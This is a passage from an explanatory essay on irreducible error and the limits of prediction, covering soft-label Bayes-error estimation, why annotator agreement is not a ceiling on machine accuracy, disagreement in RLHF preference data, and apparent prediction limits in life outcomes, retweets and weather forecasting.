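Ushio and colleagues correct such distortions by calibrating the soft labels against ordinary labels, one for each case, from the process they want to predict. For CIFAR-10, they use the original labels for this and treat the CIFAR-10H votes as the distorted soft labels.

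Calibration alone is not enough, as the calibrated forecaster who always says 0.5 showed. If two equally common classes are completely distinct, such soft labels give an estimate of 50% when the Bayes error is zero. Ushio and colleagues therefore use isotonic calibration, which retains the order of the soft labels while changing their values:

1. Sort the cases by their distorted soft labels, from lowest to highest.
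2. Find the sequence of probabilities that never decreases and has the smallest squared distance from the ordinary labels.
3. Average the smaller of each new probability and its complement.

Suppose five pictures have soft labels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and ordinary labels of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Between the second and third pictures, the ordinary label falls while the soft label rises, so the procedure replaces both ordinary labels with their average, 0.5. The new probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the estimate is 0.2. The distorted soft labels would have given 0.3. Five pictures are far too few for a real estimate, but the steps are the same for 10,000.

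Ushio and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the Bayes error as the sample grows, provided that the distorted soft labels still rank the cases correctly by how likely they are to be positive. The annotators can still be too hesitant or too bold, and can lean towards one class. The guaranteed margin of error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times when the true soft labels are available.

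Correct ranking is a weaker requirement than correct probabilities, but the shrunken pictures may still not meet it. Shrinking might turn a clearly visible frog in the grass into a green blur while leaving a half-hidden horse recognisable, which would reverse their order in the ranking. When the order is wrong, the procedure averages over cases that really differ, and with a large sample this makes the estimate too high.

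On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the uncorrected soft labels led to severe overestimates of the lowest possible error, while isotonic calibration produced much more reasonable values. Another common calibration method, which sorts the cases into 25 bins, gave an estimate for Fashion-MNIST well above the error rate of an existing classifier, even though the lowest possible error can't be higher than any classifier's error rate.

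### Rare classes and rankings

The error rate is a poor measure when one class is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a doctor who declares everyone healthy is wrong only 1% of the time. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, September 2026) extended the soft-label approach to two measures that avoid this problem. The balanced error rate, or BER, averages the error rates for positive and negative cases. (Some other papers use BER to mean the Bayes error rate.) The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half.

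Let θ be the share of positive cases. The best possible balanced error rate is

½ × average of min(p/θ, (1 − p)/(1 − θ))

and a judge achieves it by answering "positive" whenever p is at least θ, instead of at least 0.5. In the clinic without the blood test, θ is 0.75. The judge therefore calls the first kind of patient ill and the second kind healthy. This misses 40% of the ill patients and wrongly alarms 20% of the healthy ones, which gives a balanced error rate of 30%. The rule that minimises ordinary error, "ill" for everyone, has a balanced error rate of 50%, no better than guessing. The best possible AUC for the clinic is 0.70.

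Each of the two optimal values has two unbiased estimators, and the paper includes a test for choosing the one that varies less from sample to sample. Distorted soft labels first go through the same isotonic calibration as before. The guarantees weaken as one class becomes rarer, because the formulas divide by its share. Estimates for a rare disease, where these measures are most useful, therefore need an especially large sample.

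The estimators were tested on 10,000 artificial cases, about 20% of them positive. The true optimal values were 0.0787 for the balanced error rate and 0.977 for the AUC. The estimates were close to both, even when the soft labels were underconfident or overconfident, as long as the labels were calibrated. Without calibration, the estimates were off by about ten times the width of the confidence intervals.

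A further experiment tested how much disorder the method can tolerate by adding random noise to the soft labels, which reversed the order of some pairs of cases. The average estimates stayed close to the true values when up to 2.4% of pairs were reversed. At 4.9% and above, no confidence interval contained the true value, and the errors grew with the disorder. These thresholds come from one artificial distribution, and the share of reversed pairs in real data is unknown because measuring it would require the true probabilities.

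### Testing an estimator without the right answer

The true Bayes error of a real dataset is also unknown, so researchers have to test estimators indirectly. Renggli and colleagues proposed a test called FeeBee in 2021, in which a researcher adds noise to the labels. Suppose the best known classifier has an error rate of 4%, so the Bayes error is between 0 and 4%. If the researcher replaces half of the labels with coin tosses, the Bayes error of the noisy data must be between 25% and 27%. An estimator loses points if its estimate is outside this range. The researcher repeats the test at many noise levels, and the range narrows as the noise increases.

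Ushio and colleagues used FeeBee to compare ten calibration methods on six real datasets. Isotonic calibration was among the best three on five of them. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, was among the best three on all six, although their proof does not cover it. On Fashion-MNIST, the average violation was 0.0024 for isotonic calibration and 0.088 for beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve.

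The September 2026 paper adapts the test to the balanced error rate and the AUC. To show that the test detects bias, Ushio and colleagues added errors of up to 0.15 to their estimates. The estimates varied no more from sample to sample than before, so checking their variability would not have revealed the bias. But the average violation rose from 0 to 0.030 for the balanced error rate and to 0.040 for the AUC.

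They acknowledge that a bias can escape the test if it shrinks quickly enough as the damage increases. Soft labels in the wrong order can cause such a bias. In a large sample, an isotonic estimate that is too high, but still below the error rate of the best known classifier, stays within the permitted range at every level of damage. A good score therefore does not prove that the order is right, and an inflated estimate would make people look closer to the limit than they are.

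### What an estimate certifies

At best, such an estimate gives the lowest possible error for one dataset, one set of inputs and one labelling process. The 3.478% estimate for Fashion-MNIST applies to greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, a particular mix of clothes and the annotators who labelled them. The original colour photographs are much clearer and might have a lower minimum error. The confidence interval accounts for random sampling of pictures, but not for bias in the annotators' votes. To calculate headroom from the estimate, a researcher would have to measure human error on the same pictures and against the same kind of label.

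The labelling process is harder to interpret when the labels are expert judgments. Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error of decisions to accept or reject papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They averaged the reviewers' scores for each paper and used the final decisions to convert these averages into probabilities of acceptance. The estimates ranged from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. This error is irreducible only if the official who decides accepts each paper at random, with the probability that its score implies. If the decision also depends on the written reviews or the paper itself, someone who has read them could predict it better. Ushio and colleagues describe the Bayes error of such decisions as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. But the labels record what the conference decided, which may differ from what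 a paper deserved.

This difficulty is greater in geopolitical forecasting, because an election happens only once and nobody can collect 50 independent outcomes for it. A researcher could instead use forecasters' probabilities as distorted soft labels and calibrate them against what happened. The proof would then hold only if the forecasters had ranked all the events correctly by their true probability. If they had overlooked a useful clue, some events would be in the wrong order, and the method would estimate the lowest possible error for a person who knew only their forecasts. That error is higher than the lowest possible error for a person who had all their information and used it perfectly, so the method would understate how much a better forecaster could improve.

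## Does disagreement between human judges set a ceiling for machines?

The rate at which human judges agree does not limit how well a machine can perform, though many researchers treat it as a limit. If two radiologists give the same reading only 70% of the time, a machine could still score above 70%. Low agreement can even mean that a machine has more room to improve on a single judge.

### Two measures of agreement

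Inter-annotator agreement is how often people who label the same items independently give the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Two people who toss coins will agree half of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) warns that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people label two sets of 100 comments as offensive or harmless. Each person calls 50 comments offensive in the first set and 10 in the second.

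| Comments each person calls offensive | Both say offensive | They differ | Both say harmless | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the second set, the two people never call the same comment offensive. They still agree on 80% of comments, because they both call most of them harmless.

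### The belief in a ceiling

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) took as its main hypothesis that agreement between human annotators sets a ceiling for classifiers. Annotators labelled over 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive, and labelled about 15% of them twice. The researchers compared agreement between annotators with the performance of a trained classifier, using Krippendorff's alpha for both. Alpha resembles kappa, but here it also penalises confusing negative with positive more than confusing either with neutral.

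Some of the results look like a ceiling. The Polish classifier peaked at 0.536 after 150,000 tweets, just below the annotators' 0.571, and further tweets did not help. The English classifier had reached 0.516, compared with the annotators' 0.613, and was still improving.

But the classifier scored higher than the annotators for Bulgarian (0.378 against 0.367), for German, and for a set of tweets about Dow Jones shares. Mozetič and colleagues responded that agreement below 0.4, as in the Bulgarian and German data, is a poor guide to a task's difficulty. For the share tweets, where agreement was 0.438, they pointed out that few tweets had two labels. These cautions about the data are reasonable, but agreement between annotators does not limit a classifier's score if the classifier can exceed it whenever agreement is low.

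### Why the belief is wrong

Suppose that one of two labels is better for each item, and that two judges each give the better label 80% of the time, independently. They are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A model that always gives the better label agrees with each judge on 80% of items. Its accuracy is 100%, so a researcher who took the judges' 68% agreement as the ceiling on accuracy would set the ceiling 32 points too low.

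The same holds for other levels of skill. If each judge is right with probability a, the model's agreement with a judge exceeds the judges' agreement with each other by (2a − 1)(1 − a). The gap is positive whenever a is between 0.5 and 1, and it is largest at a = 0.75, where it reaches 12.5 percentage points.

The nearest-neighbour inequality gives a range for the limit on how well a model can predict one judge's labels. If p is the probability that a judge calls a particular item positive, two interchangeable judges disagree about that item with probability 2p(1 − p), just as a case and its nearest neighbour do. So when judges disagree on 32% of items, the lowest possible error in predicting a judge's label is between 20% and 32%, and the best possible model agrees with a judge on 68% to 80% of items. The best model therefore agrees with a judge at least as often as another judge does, and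 exactly as often only if every item is either unanimous or evenly split.

### Counterexamples and simulations

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) looked for the origin of the belief that agreement between human annotators limits how well a machine can score. They quote six papers that state this outright, but neither they nor a professional literature search service could find a source that established it. They did find six papers with a total of 20 language-processing systems that scored above the annotators' agreement. The median agreement was 0.75 and the systems' median score was 0.836. One of these papers was about detecting lies in real trials, a task at which people are only slightly better than chance.

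These 20 systems can't show how common the exceptions are, because they were found by searching for exceptions. Most of the comparisons also mix two measures. The systems are scored by F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, while human agreement is often measured by kappa. The two are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero, as it often is when annotators mark phrases in a text. Otherwise the comparison favours the machine.

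*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoided this problem by simulating both the annotators and the model and scoring them the same way. Each item was a single number, and the higher the number, the more likely an annotator was to label it positive. Two annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learned from the training labels. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators.

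In that experiment, the annotators followed identical rules and differed only by chance. A second experiment varied how much the annotators' thresholds differed, how random their answers were, whether the model lacked a second number the annotators could see, and whether the model's answers were partly random. The model lost in eight of the 54 combinations. It lacked the second number in all eight, and its answers were also partly random in seven. When the annotators had different thresholds, the model's lead tended to grow, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

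The annotators outscored the model only when they had information it lacked, so headroom has to be measured with both given the same information. Agreement is still a useful predictor of the model's score. In the first experiment, the model tended to score higher in runs where the annotators agreed more (a correlation of 0.48). Richie and colleagues suspect that this correlation, along with the poor models of earlier decades, made agreement look like a ceiling.

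An apparent ceiling can also result from a flaw in the method. By 2020, programs that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEGs) as normal or abnormal had reached almost 90% accuracy on a standard test. Gemein and colleagues conjectured that the ceiling was close to 90%, based on how often experts agree in routine practice. Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues then reported 99.0% in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024). Earlier programs had typically cut each recording into short windows and averaged the results, so a brief abnormality could disappear in the average. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a second model to combine the results from the windows.

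Their test set contained only 276 recordings, from a collection whose compilers had chosen recordings to suit machine learning. On a larger and more varied collection, the method reached 86.7%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as close to the assumed ceiling. The conjecture was wrong about the first collection, but it is still unknown whether the second has a ceiling, because the agreement rate cannot show whether one exists.

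### How averaging creates headroom

The judges who are right 80% of the time have headroom of 20 percentage points, all of it due to judge noise. If they were right only 70% of the time, their agreement would fall from 68% to 58% and their headroom would rise to 30 points. Combining judges easily recovers much of this headroom. A majority vote of three independent judges with 80% accuracy is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 94.2%.

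A model can average out individual judges' errors even if each training item has only one label, because it learns which label is more common among similar items. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes how a model that always gives its most probable answer can outperform the experts who supplied its training data, provided their errors are uncorrelated.

However, low agreement between human judges does not guarantee room for a machine to do better. Two judges would also agree on 68% of items if they were certain about 36% and had to guess on the rest because they lacked the necessary information. A better judge with the same information would have to guess on those items too.

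*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed that a model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged from 11 personality-test scores whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that psychologist's judgments, without using the real diagnoses. The resulting model weighs the evidence much as the psychologist does, but is not affected by boredom, fatigue or distraction.

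| Source of the judgment | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Simple formula developed with actual diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Best weighted sum for these patients | 0.46 |

The models beat 25 of the 29 psychologists. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and compared it with the psychologist on the other nine tenths, the model still won 72% of the time.

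A model of a typical psychologist is only slightly more accurate than the psychologist, because it removes some skill along with the noise. The best weighted sum of the scores has a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnosis, and the typical model has a correlation of 0.68 with that sum, so the model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist's ratings have a correlation of only 0.77 with the model, which alone would reduce the accuracy to 0.24. The psychologist also has some skill that a weighted sum cannot capture, such as noticing a telling combination of scores, which raises the accuracy to about 0.28.

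Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists helped more than modelling one of them, but it closed less than half of the gap between the typical psychologist and the simple formula. Much of the remaining gap came from shared error, because the group gave some of the scores the wrong weight. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a similar account of panels of AI judges. If only one of k judges favours models from its own family, averaging reduces the effect of that preference to 1/k of its size, but it does not reduce a preference that all the judges share.

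Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies of such models in medicine, business, education and other fields. Overall, the models were more accurate than the judges, though usually by only a few hundredths, as in Goldberg's data. Among the exceptions, clinicians who estimated patients' IQ from inkblot tests beat their models by 0.14 to 0.17. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the models' advantage depended on whether the judges were experts or novices.

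The more judges differ, the more averaging can help. In a summary of *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein describe a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. If courts instead imposed the average of nine judges' independent sentences, two such panels would typically differ by about 1.2 years.

People can gain much of a machine's advantage in consistency by working in groups. A hospital could ask five doctors instead of one, although it would have to pay for five opinions. A panel has less room for improvement than a single judge, so anyone who claims that people are close to the limit should say which they mean.

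### Asking the same person twice

Two people can disagree because they have different standards or because each is inconsistent. Repeat labelling helps separate these causes. If someone gives the same item a different label two weeks later, a stable difference in standards cannot explain the change.

Researchers rarely measure how often people agree with their own earlier judgments. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics did so. In its own experiment, 16 people labelled 200 items from four language tasks, such as recognising offensive comments, and labelled them again after two weeks. On average, two people agreed on 66.7% of items, while one person agreed with their own earlier label on 74.2%. People therefore contradicted themselves more than three quarters as often as they disagreed with each other. The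 experiment deliberately used items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so both agreement figures are probably lower than for ordinary data.

Mozetič and colleagues found a different pattern in their German tweets. Two people labelled over 90% of them. On the alpha scale, self-agreement was 0.590 for one and 0.760 for the other, but agreement between annotators was only 0.344. Most of the disagreement must have come from stable differences in how the two people used the labels.

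Asking the same person again averages out only that person's inconsistency. *Decision System Engineering* estimates that inconsistency makes up at least 20% of a person's own error when the second guess follows immediately and at least 49% when it comes three weeks later. The rest is personal bias, which only other people's judgments can average out.

Having people label the same items twice cannot show whether a stable disagreement between them is a legitimate difference of opinion or a persistent mistake. *Consistency is Key* proposed that an item is probably a matter of perspective if people disagree with each other but repeat their own labels, and probably ambiguous or difficult if they also change their own labels. To test this, two experts classified the items as straightforward, ambiguous or subjective. Their classifications did not explain the agreement rates, and the experts agreed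 poorly with each other, with scores of 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task.

### When there is no single right answer

The discussion so far has assumed that each item has one right answer, which judges might miss. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that this assumption is often false for language. People can agree on whether a picture contains a bird, but may reasonably differ on whether a comment is toxic. If someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies that they are just mad at their agent, people may also differ on whether that means yes or no. Plank calls these plausible differences "human label variation" and distinguishes them from errors such as lapses of attention. One study that Plank cites found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

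Improving the task is one way to distinguish disagreement caused by error from disagreement caused by differences between the judges. According to *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), clearer instructions and correcting mistakes can generally resolve disagreement that comes from human or methodological error. Disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences is information about those people, and the paper argues that researchers should record and analyse it.

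"Better than human" has no clear meaning when people can legitimately disagree. Suppose that 60% of people find a comment offensive. A model that labels it offensive agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time. The model is better than a person at predicting what people will say, and soft labels can be used to estimate the limit on such predictions. But the other 40% have not made a mistake, so the model's answer is no more correct than theirs.

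Headroom is then undefined until someone decides whose judgment counts. Suppose that 80% of one group and 30% of another find a comment offensive. If the first group makes up 60% of the annotators, 60% of all annotators will call it offensive. If it makes up 30%, only 45% will. The majority label changes although nobody has changed their mind, so a model that was right under the first mix of annotators is wrong under the second. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups and that models trained on those votes can learn the same bias.

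### Preferences that train language models

This problem affects language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare or score responses, and a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually combine different people's preferences into one label, which treats disagreement as noise.

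*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human preferences between paired responses: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs for which nobody had more than a slight preference. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

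The researchers then classified the causes of a sample of these disagreements, allowing more than one cause for each. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%. Many people disagreed because they wanted different things, such as a short answer or a detailed one.

Standard reward models largely fail to reflect disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores, which range from 1 to 5. When annotators agreed on the better response, the model predicted an average difference of 1.57 points between the two responses. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, it still predicted a difference of 1.34 points. A language model trained with these rewards would learn to favor one side's preference almost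 as strongly as if the annotators had agreed.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether all these answers express preferences. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to an equivalent request worded differently.

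These findings have opposite implications for whether a model can surpass human judges. If people have stable but different tastes, there is no single standard by which a model could surpass them, but if their answers are mostly noise around a shared view, a model could predict that view better than any of them. Most preference datasets can't distinguish these cases because they rarely ask the same person to rate the same response twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues note.

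Removing inconsistent annotators also changes the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average, and excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly an effect of the scale, since a person who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model, but it does make the model reflect a more cautious group of people.

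## Which apparent limits to prediction have held?

Repeated failure is another common reason for believing that a task has a high irreducible error. When hundreds of capable people try to predict something from good data and all of them fail, the remaining error looks like chance. Some of these apparent limits have survived new attempts as recent as October 2026. Others were overcome when somebody tried a different method on the same data, which showed that the limit had come from the earlier methods.

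### Grades, evictions and other life outcomes

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how American teenagers and their households would fare. The contest used data from a long-running study of families with a child born in a large US city around 2000. By the time the child was nine, the study had collected 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families through interviews, tests and home visits. In 2017, 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back.

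The score was R², which compares the predictions with a constant guess:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of always predicting the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables did almost as well and beat many of the teams. Three of its variables described the mother when the child was born (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

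This result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that fairly simple tools can extract almost all the accuracy that some data allow. (Narayanan co-authored the paper.) But an R² of 0.2 shows only that irreducible error is at most 80% of the variance. It could be much lower if every team missed something.

The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, and combining them did not substantially improve accuracy. This would happen if each team had roughly found the true average outcome for each kind of family, because the remaining error would then be noise in the outcomes. It would also happen if all the teams had missed the same pattern.

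### What the surveys missed

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the contest's best algorithm had predicted. They divide the error into two parts:

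expected squared error = average variance among people with identical inputs + average squared gap between the prediction and those people's true average

The first part is the irreducible error. They call the second "learning error", and it is the algorithm's headroom.

Some of the irreducible error came from events after the last survey. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy at an online school spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His average that term was 1.75 out of 4, but the prediction was 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

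Other errors came from facts that the surveys had left out or recorded too crudely. An elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. The girl's average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Another girl had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police. Her average was 1.25, but the algorithm had predicted 2.71.

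A better survey could have recorded the helpful neighbour or the violence at home, but nobody could have known when the child was nine about a death that came years later. All three count as irreducible error for the contest, because its inputs were fixed.

Learning error would have been hard to avoid too. Even if an expert could reduce the variables to 1,000 and rule out interactions between more than two of them, an algorithm would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from about 2,000 children. Surveying more children would reduce the learning error but leave the irreducible error unchanged. Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error, but might increase the learning error because the algorithm would have more to estimate from the same number of children.

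The interviews can't show how much each source contributed to the error. They also rely on explanations after the fact, and an event that may explain one child's poor grades, such as a parent's death, does not ruin every child's grades. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of missing questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. This suggests that many causes, each important to only a few children, account for much of the error.

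### More models, registers and language models

A much larger modeling effort using the same survey data has predicted outcomes little better. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for the median outcome the chosen model's R² was only 0.01 higher than a single-variable formula's. On outcomes both studies covered, the results were similar to those of the contest's winners.

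A few outcomes were much easier to predict, and a simple formula was usually enough for them too. The child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33 for measured height at 15. Adding height percentile at age nine raised it to 0.62, the same as the best of the complex models. Outcomes measured by scales that combine several questions had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Chance variation in single answers partly cancels out in a scale, just as we would have learned more about the boy from several years of grades than from his grades for one term in the basement.

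This is strong evidence about ordinary machine learning on about 2,000 families. It is weaker evidence about the information in the survey, because the models resembled those in the original contest. The procedure selected at most 50 variables for each model by considering each variable's association with the outcome separately, so it could discard variables that matter only in combination. Cantrell and colleagues name newer methods they have not yet tried, such as models pretrained on many other data tables.

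Researchers in the Netherlands were able to test whether more cases would improve predictions. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report a contest in which 147 participants tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part used official registers covering about six million people, and the other used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382. The researchers scored the predictions by F1.

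The register results look like a limit on prediction. The best model, which combined many decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.59. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. A language model and another neural network trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57. Adding data beyond about 100,000 people made little difference, and the five best models all missed the same 21% of new parents.

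But the best survey model scored 0.76 after training on fewer than 1,000 people with known outcomes. It led partly because births were more common in the survey sample. When Sivak and colleagues made the birth rates in the two samples comparable, the survey score fell to 0.63. On the same group of people, though, the survey model still had the lower squared error. Its main advantage was that the survey had asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A model using only those answers scored 0.64 on the original sample. The plateau in the register results was therefore at most a limit on prediction from register data.

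Sivak and colleagues also used a simulation to estimate a limit that didn't depend on how well existing models had predicted. They simulated people whose age, partnership and wish for a child were known. Chance determined when a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy led to a birth and whether contraception failed. A model with all the relevant facts scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated version of the survey sample, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower. Missing information or weak methods may explain the gap, but so may chance events the simulation omitted, such as separations and job losses.

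Individual lifespans look even less predictable from basic social data. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best combination of algorithms reached an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years.

Language models may help more by making new kinds of input usable. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 and reported accuracy close to or better than that of genetic data or expert assessment. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) turned survey records into written life histories and trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on them. They wanted to supplement a small survey with information about people's lives that the model had already learned, which the contestants' algorithms lacked.

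### Retweets

Social media provides far more cases than a survey. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how many times Twitter users would pass on a link. They used 852 million tweets by 51 million people from February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last week.

| Information the model used | R² |
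|---|---|
| Content of the link, including its past success | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | Almost 0.2 |
| User's past success added | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete data | Up to 0.48 |

The user's average number of past retweets predicted almost as well alone as all the features did together. An earlier study had reached an R² of about 0.34, so better data and models raised the apparent limit, but more than half of the variance remained unexplained.

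Martin and colleagues infer that much of the rest is due to chance. A single feature did almost as well as all of them together, but this doesn't establish the inference, because the other features may have been poor. For instance, the models received a topic and a source for each link, but not the picture or article itself. They did have data on how earlier tweets of the same link had done, which should reflect its appeal even if nobody can explain it. The researchers also mention that the earlier study's predictions were well calibrated, but good calibration doesn't rule out better predictions, since even a forecaster who always says 0.5 can be calibrated.

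Martin and colleagues' better argument is a simulation that shows how chance could limit prediction. They built an artificial network of seven million users in which each person who receives a link passes it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. A few lucky early retweets can lead to many more. When all links were about equally appealing, someone who knew the network and each link's exact appeal could predict far better than the models did on Twitter. But even a small error in estimating a link's appeal, or slight variation in appeal between links, greatly reduced this accuracy. They conclude that the practical limit is probably close to the accuracy they achieved on Twitter.

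Predictions made after a link has begun to spread are much more accurate than those made in advance, because they can take early luck into account, but this is a different task from predicting the spread beforehand. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar problem with forecasts of scientists' h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers they have written. The forecasts look impressive mostly because the index is cumulative, so its current value already accounts for much of its future value.

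### The two-week weather horizon

The best-known apparent limit on prediction is that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. Charney and colleagues found in 1966 that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, so they would grow about sevenfold in two weeks. Edward Lorenz gave the idea its theoretical basis in 1969 with what people now call the butterfly effect.

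This limit is stricter than the one on Heninger's pinball table, where making the camera five times more precise always lets you predict about one more bounce. In the atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes seven days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, half as long to spread from smaller systems to medium-sized ones, and so on. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, which never exceeds 14 however small the original error is. Conventional models with more realistic physics have since moved the estimated limit to 15 to 20 days, or a little more.

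Machine learning has clearly overturned a different belief about weather. Researchers once estimated that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that this estimate assumed a forecaster who searches for a past day that resembles today, which is essentially the nearest-neighbour rule. Neural networks instead learn how the weather changes from one step to the next, so the estimate does not apply to them. Trained on about 40 years of records, they beat the best physics-based models on many measures.

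The two-week horizon itself has moved only in hindsight. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to search for better starting conditions:

1. Start with the recorded state of the atmosphere and run the model forward.
2. Compare the forecast with the weather that actually followed.
3. Calculate which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, make them and run the model again.
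4. Repeat this many times, gradually extending the forecast.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. Adjusting the starting states reduced the average error ten days ahead by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. A subset of 61 forecasts, adjusted over 32 days, remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33.

No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method uses the weather it is meant to predict. The result therefore does not reduce the irreducible error given today's observations. Vonich and Hakim claim only that suitable starting states exist. If they are right, better measurements of the atmosphere might one day allow much longer forecasts.

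The adjustments might also compensate for GraphCast's own faults. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather. Its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts became worse. Part of the improvement was therefore specific to GraphCast, although Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted information. The average adjustment made physical sense, since it strengthened a tropical circulation that other evidence suggests the records underestimate.

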